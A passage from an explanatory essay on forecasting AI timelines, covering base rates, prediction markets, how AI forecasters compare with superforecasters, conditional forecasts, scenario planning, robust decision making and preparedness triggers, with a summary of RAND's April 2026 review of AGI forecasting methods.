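Base rates work well for forecasting border changes because there are many countries with long histories, and most borders don't move in a given year. A forecaster can start with how often similar borders have moved, then adjust for a local war or independence movement.

An event that has never happened has a base rate of zero, but forecasters should not conclude that it is impossible. In 1997 Tetlock also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which had not happened since 1945. Specialists on nuclear weapons put the probability of it happening in the next ten years at 5 per cent on average, and non-specialists put it at 13 per cent. It did not happen, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a single use by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists an average Brier score of 0.85 and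 the non-specialists 0.73. We therefore cannot tell whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

Even a base rate above zero can mislead if the causes have changed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and that AI solved one in September. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the prizes began, and the forecasters' estimate was close to that rate. But the rate described human mathematicians and was no longer relevant by 2026.

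### Markets and platforms for AI dates

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents can be read as a 30 per cent chance that the event will happen. Anyone with good reason to think the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

Prediction markets work less well for distant dates. Suppose a trader thinks the Singularity has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2045, and could earn 4 per cent a year elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 at the end of 2045 if the Singularity has arrived is worth about 28 cents to the trader today, because the money is tied up for 19 years. Unless the market pays interest, its price will look like a forecast of 28 per cent. The trader may offer even less because a Singularity could make money worthless or leave nobody to pay out. Metaculus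 awards points instead of money, which avoids the interest problem, but its forecasters still wait decades to learn how well they did.

The answer also depends on the question's exact wording. Metaculus's best-known question about general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on a broad set of exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from its instructions. AI could take over most office work without meeting this definition if robots were still too clumsy to build the car.

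Adding conditions to a definition of AGI tends to make the forecast date later. If four conditions each have a 70 per cent chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all four are met is 24 per cent if they are independent, and as high as 70 per cent if they are always met together. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires no robot, but it does require excellence at nearly every task in every office job. Because the definitions differ, it is hard to say how much of the gap between Metaculus's date of 2033 and the experts' 2050 reflects real disagreement about AI.

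Tetlock and colleagues recommend testing a question's wording by imagining that a clairvoyant has to answer it. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what the question means, the wording is too vague. Their question about nuclear weapons counted a country only if it officially declared that it had them and had tested at least one. Israel, which most experts believe has had nuclear weapons for decades, therefore counted as a "no".

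Vague wording is a bigger problem in long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1975 forecast that an American satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates" by 2000, which doesn't specify whether one channel or the whole system had to reach that speed. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier to check against the actual figure of about 6.2 billion.

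People with money at stake look for gaps between a question's wording and its obvious meaning. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander considers this a serious weakness of prediction markets. A market price for "AGI by 2030" is partly a forecast about AI and partly a forecast of how the market's judges will interpret their rules.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani et al., 2025) introduced a test made up entirely of questions about the future, so no model can have seen the answers. About half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and the rest from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

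The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasts with those of superforecasters. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. By July 2026 several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI, which has several models research each question and then combines their forecasts.

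The human data in this comparison are out of date. Superforecasters last took part in 2024 and answered different questions, so the institute adjusts statistically for differences in difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the tournament data support its point, since teamwork and frequent updating were both associated with better scores. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

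Some AI systems may also owe their scores on market questions to the market prices they are shown. Good Judgment points out that one earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked ForecastBench's scores in August and found that no AI entrant had reliably beaten the market price it was given. The superforecasters had not either, which limits what the test can show about either group.

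Metaculus compares a team of its ten best-performing AI systems with ten professional forecasters on the same new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20 points per question behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap shrank to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, and a gap that small could easily be chance. Individual people still took the top four places. A team of all 274 AI systems was 12 points behind the professionals, so a larger team is not always better if most of the added members are weak.

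An AI system from the company Preseen finished third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer competition, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville is a forecaster who works with Preseen.

AI forecasts are also much cheaper. Alexander paid $8 for an AI estimate of the chance that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes to produce an answer of 7 per cent, citing 212 sources. A second company's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how one read the question. These estimates are reassuringly consistent, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because all three may have relied on the same base rates and published research.

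None of these results measures how well AI systems forecast decades ahead. Most of the questions were settled within months, and for such questions it helps a great deal to gather the latest news quickly and check every relevant data series. Those skills will probably matter less for forecasts about 2050. Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A forecast of the Singularity depends on many such questions. The institute's researchers are now testing AI systems on a strategy computer game, where the researchers can replay the game's history with one thing changed.

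Testing AI models' long-range forecasting on past events is difficult because their training data includes the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites research showing that models cannot reliably forecast as if they lacked that information, even when asked to. A fair test of 25-year forecasts would require either waiting 25 years or using a model trained only on text from before 2001, which would have far less to learn from than today's models.

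## Making decisions without a reliable date

A forecaster who cannot say whether the Singularity is five years away or fifty can still help people decide what to do. For many decisions, the best choice is the same across a wide range of probabilities. For the rest, it helps to know which disagreement affects the choice, and whether some plan would work tolerably well whoever is right.

### When forecasters can disagree and still agree on what to do

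Suppose one forecaster gives the Singularity a 5 per cent chance of beginning in any given year, and another gives it 20 per cent. Over the next three years, their chances come to about 14 per cent (1 − 0.95³) and 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³). A government is considering a precaution that covers those three years and would avert a loss ten times its cost. The precaution is worth taking if the chance is above 10 per cent, so both forecasters should support it.

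If the loss is only three times the cost, the precaution is worth taking only when the chance is above one in three. The forecaster who says 14 per cent should now oppose it, and the one who says 49 per cent should still support it. They disagree only when the loss is between about two and seven times the cost.

The same arithmetic shows how much a better forecast is worth. A minister who thinks the two forecasters equally likely to be right would put the three-year chance at 31.5 per cent and narrowly reject the precaution when the ratio is three. If research showed that the forecaster who says 49 per cent was right, the minister would take the precaution and gain, on average, 0.46 times its cost (3 × 0.488 − 1). The minister gives that result an even chance, so the research is worth up to 23 per cent of the precaution's cost. When the ratio is ten, the research is worth nothing, because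 the minister would take the precaution whichever forecaster was right.

The size of the loss is often harder to estimate than the date. If the precaution works only half the time, the ratio falls from ten to five and the forecasters disagree again. RAND, a research organisation, described the wider dispute in its April 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Some people argue for planning around early dates because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Others reply that premature rules have drawbacks that are easy to overlook, because they favour large companies that can afford to comply and discourage research that nobody can count. A big enough imagined loss can also justify almost any precaution. For example, if the loss is 1,000 times the cost of the precaution, any probability above 0.1 per cent is enough to justify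 it.

### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an event if something else happens first. Comparing people's conditional forecasts can show why they disagree. In this invented example, Ana and Ben disagree about whether the Singularity will begin by 2040.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI does most of the research at a leading AI company by 2028 | 80% | 10% |
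| Chance of the Singularity by 2040 if it does | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of the Singularity by 2040 if it does not | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance of the Singularity by 2040 | 50% | 15% |

They disagree only about the next two years, so they should agree by the end of 2028. If they had given the same chance for 2028 but disagreed about what would follow, the news from 2028 might not reduce their disagreement.

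The Forecasting Research Institute tried this approach in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. The researchers looked for earlier events that would change the participants' minds. The institute's *adversarial-collab* software scores a question as having no value to a forecaster who would give the same probability whatever the answer.

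Conditional forecasts can also expose disagreement between models. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, forecast that if compute growth halves, growth in AI's task time horizon will halve too. When they let the number of human researchers keep growing at its usual rate, growth in the time horizon fell by about 45 per cent instead of 50, so the assumption about researcher growth hardly matters.

It matters much more that the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes more capable AI speeds up research even on the same computers. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for research doubles the pace. By the time AI outperforms top human experts, its greater capability alone makes research ten times as fast as when AI first automated coding. The first half of the progress between those two stages takes about 15 months, and the second half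 about three. If computing power doubled only once a year, the model would give a total of roughly 22 months instead of 18, while Whitfill and colleagues' rule would give 36.

The two models measure progress on different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that they differ on how far AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing would test this.

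Disagreements about the economy can have a different source. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to forecast American growth, first overall and then under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The median forecasts of annual growth to 2030 were 2.0 per cent for slow progress, 2.6 per cent for moderate and 3.3 per cent for rapid.

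The researchers then split the variance of the forecasts by source. About 84 per cent came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1 per cent from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. The last figure is so small partly because the economists expected AI to make little difference to growth. Someone who moves 10 percentage points of probability from moderate to rapid progress raises their growth forecast by only 0.07 points.

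The scenarios were broad, so two economists may have imagined different AI systems when reading the same scenario. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because the economists' written explanations were fairly consistent.

Even for 2050, and assuming rapid AI progress, the economists' combined forecast gave only a 10 per cent chance of growth above 8.4 per cent a year, a rate that would double the economy about every eight and a half years. Better forecasts of AI would therefore do little to resolve the disagreement between these economists and someone who dates the Singularity to when output doubles in a single year.

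A conditional forecast does not measure the effect of a policy. Compute growth might halve because investors had lost faith in AI, and whatever put them off might also slow AI progress. A government that wants to know the effect of limiting computing power has to ask what would happen if it imposed the limit itself.

### Scenario planning

Scenario planners describe several different futures in detail and ask how an organisation would cope with each. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting* explains that even an unlikely scenario can be useful, because thinking about extremes can lead people to prepare early.

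The delivery company UPS used scenario planning before it moved into retail. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, senior managers considered four scenarios. One of them, "Brave New World", described a deregulated global market and led them to invest in shops. UPS bought the chain Mail Boxes Etc. in 2001.

Nobody knows what UPS would have done without the scenarios, so we can't tell from this story whether they improved the decision. The same article describes evidence of scenarios' effect on executives' judgement as almost nonexistent, and reports that the few experiments have conflicting results. Scenario planning takes up much of managers' time, but the European Environment Agency examined 52 studies and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that people often claim.

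Vivid scenarios can also mislead. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would also break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though adding a condition can never make an event more likely. Details can likewise make a story about AI seem more likely than it is. If the story has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true.

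Even experienced forecasters can present scenarios as predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write prizewinning novels and outcompete any human software engineer. But the survey had asked which of three scenarios would best match reality, so someone could choose the rapid one without expecting AI to write prizewinning novels. A reader pointed out the error in a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute agreed to correct it.

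### Plans that work in many futures

In robust decision making, analysts start with a plan instead of a forecast. They use a computer model to test the plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) calls this search scenario discovery, because each scenario is a group of futures in which the plan misses its goals. The analysts then change the plan and test it again.

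The US Bureau of Reclamation used this approach in its 2012 study of the Colorado River, with help from RAND. Nobody knew how much the climate would dry or how much water the region's cities would need. The analysts simulated the river under many combinations of climate and demand, identified the conditions that led to shortages, and looked for measures, such as saving water, that helped in most of those conditions.

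In this invented AI example, the numbers are total costs, including any damage from being unprepared. A plan's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest plan for the future that occurs.

| Plan | Singularity by 2030 | Around 2045 | Not this century | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Steady preparation | 45 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Wait | 100 | 18 | 0 | 70 |

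Steady preparation costs a little more than the cheapest plan in each of the three futures. It has the lowest expected cost if the chance of a Singularity by 2030 is between about 10 and 50 per cent and the other two futures are equally likely, so forecasters who put that chance at 15 and 45 per cent could both choose it.

The answer depends on the costs and on which futures the analysts include. If steady preparation cost 70 instead of 45 in the earliest case, its largest regret would be 40, and the emergency programme would look better. Including a far-fetched disaster can also decide the result, so analysts still need some judgement of what is likely. It is also hard to show that the method leads to better outcomes, because a water agency cannot follow two different plans over the same decades and compare the results.

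Planners can also use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six. That range is enough to justify a precaution worth taking at any chance above 10 per cent, but too wide to decide on one that requires a chance of at least one in three.

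### Triggers agreed in advance

Waiting is less risky if people agree beforehand on what would make them act. A usable trigger needs an indicator, a threshold and a response. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes one relevant to an intelligence explosion. The indicator is how long it takes to make a generational improvement in the company's models, such as the step from o1 to o3. The threshold is a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The response is to halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

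Waiting several months for confirmation prevents false alarms, but at five times the 2024 pace, three months allows as much progress as 15 months did in 2024. The framework therefore calls for the same response earlier if an AI agent is better than human research scientists. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is well short of fivefold, though the estimate concerns another company and a different baseline. A weakness of the framework is that OpenAI takes the measurements, judges the result and can rewrite the rules.

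Choosing a threshold means trading false alarms against misses. Suppose that 10 of 100 similar situations lead to a dangerous acceleration. A sensitive trigger misses one of the ten and gives 27 false alarms, while a strict trigger misses four and gives five. The sensitive trigger avoids three misses but adds 22 false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm. For AI, nobody has 100 similar situations from which to measure these error rates, and warning signs can fail in other ways too, so the rates are guesses.

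The RAND researchers suggest abandoning plans that assume a distant date once AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger could be met soon. At the current pace, AI's task time horizon would reach two working weeks in early 2027 at 50 per cent reliability, but about a year later at 80 per cent. Unless the trigger specifies a success rate, people may disagree about whether it has been met when they need to act.

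The same researchers warn against "trip wires", thresholds that automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that people expected to remain difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their meaning once AI crosses them. A reasonable compromise is to make the automatic response small, such as an emergency review within two weeks, and let the reviewers decide on any drastic measures.

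Different policies also need different triggers. RAND's researchers would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can wait until AI visibly affects jobs and wages. But governments need years to build the retraining programmes and insurance systems that would deliver that help, so they have to start before those effects appear.

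### The April 2026 review of forecasting methods

RAND's review found that the forecasting methods need work. A few small teams produce the models that shape expectations about AGI, and other researchers have not systematically replicated them or tested them under different assumptions. The results are extremely sensitive to uncertain inputs. In models that compare computers with brains, a modest change in the assumed efficiency of the brain can move the date by decades. The review rates data on computing power and investment as fairly robust, and forecasts of particular dates and economic effects as the least reliable evidence.

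Three of their eight recommendations concern the use of forecasts. Planners should treat them as scenarios to prepare for, agree on triggers for changing course, and ask conditional questions. A 20 per cent chance of some event tells an official little about whether a particular policy would change it. The other five concern better evidence:

- a wider range of methods, with more economists and historians involved
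- independent attempts to find faults in influential models
- permanent testing of AI by organisations outside the companies
- monitoring much more often than once a year
- standard measurements, inside the companies, of how much AI research AI does

The review has faults. Language models wrote most of the text, and people directed and checked it. It is not a systematic survey. It repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts. It also gives more weight to the shift towards earlier dates because several independent methods show it, although the forecasters behind those methods share much of their information.

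Independent replication would be useful whether AGI is near or far, and these faults do not weaken the case for it. Timing matters more for the rest of the programme. The RAND researchers accept that most of it would come too late if the shortest forecasts are right, and they advise starting with whatever can be done quickly. A small team could recheck a published model in months, while a new testing institute might take years to build. Measurement inside the companies has already begun, with METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic.
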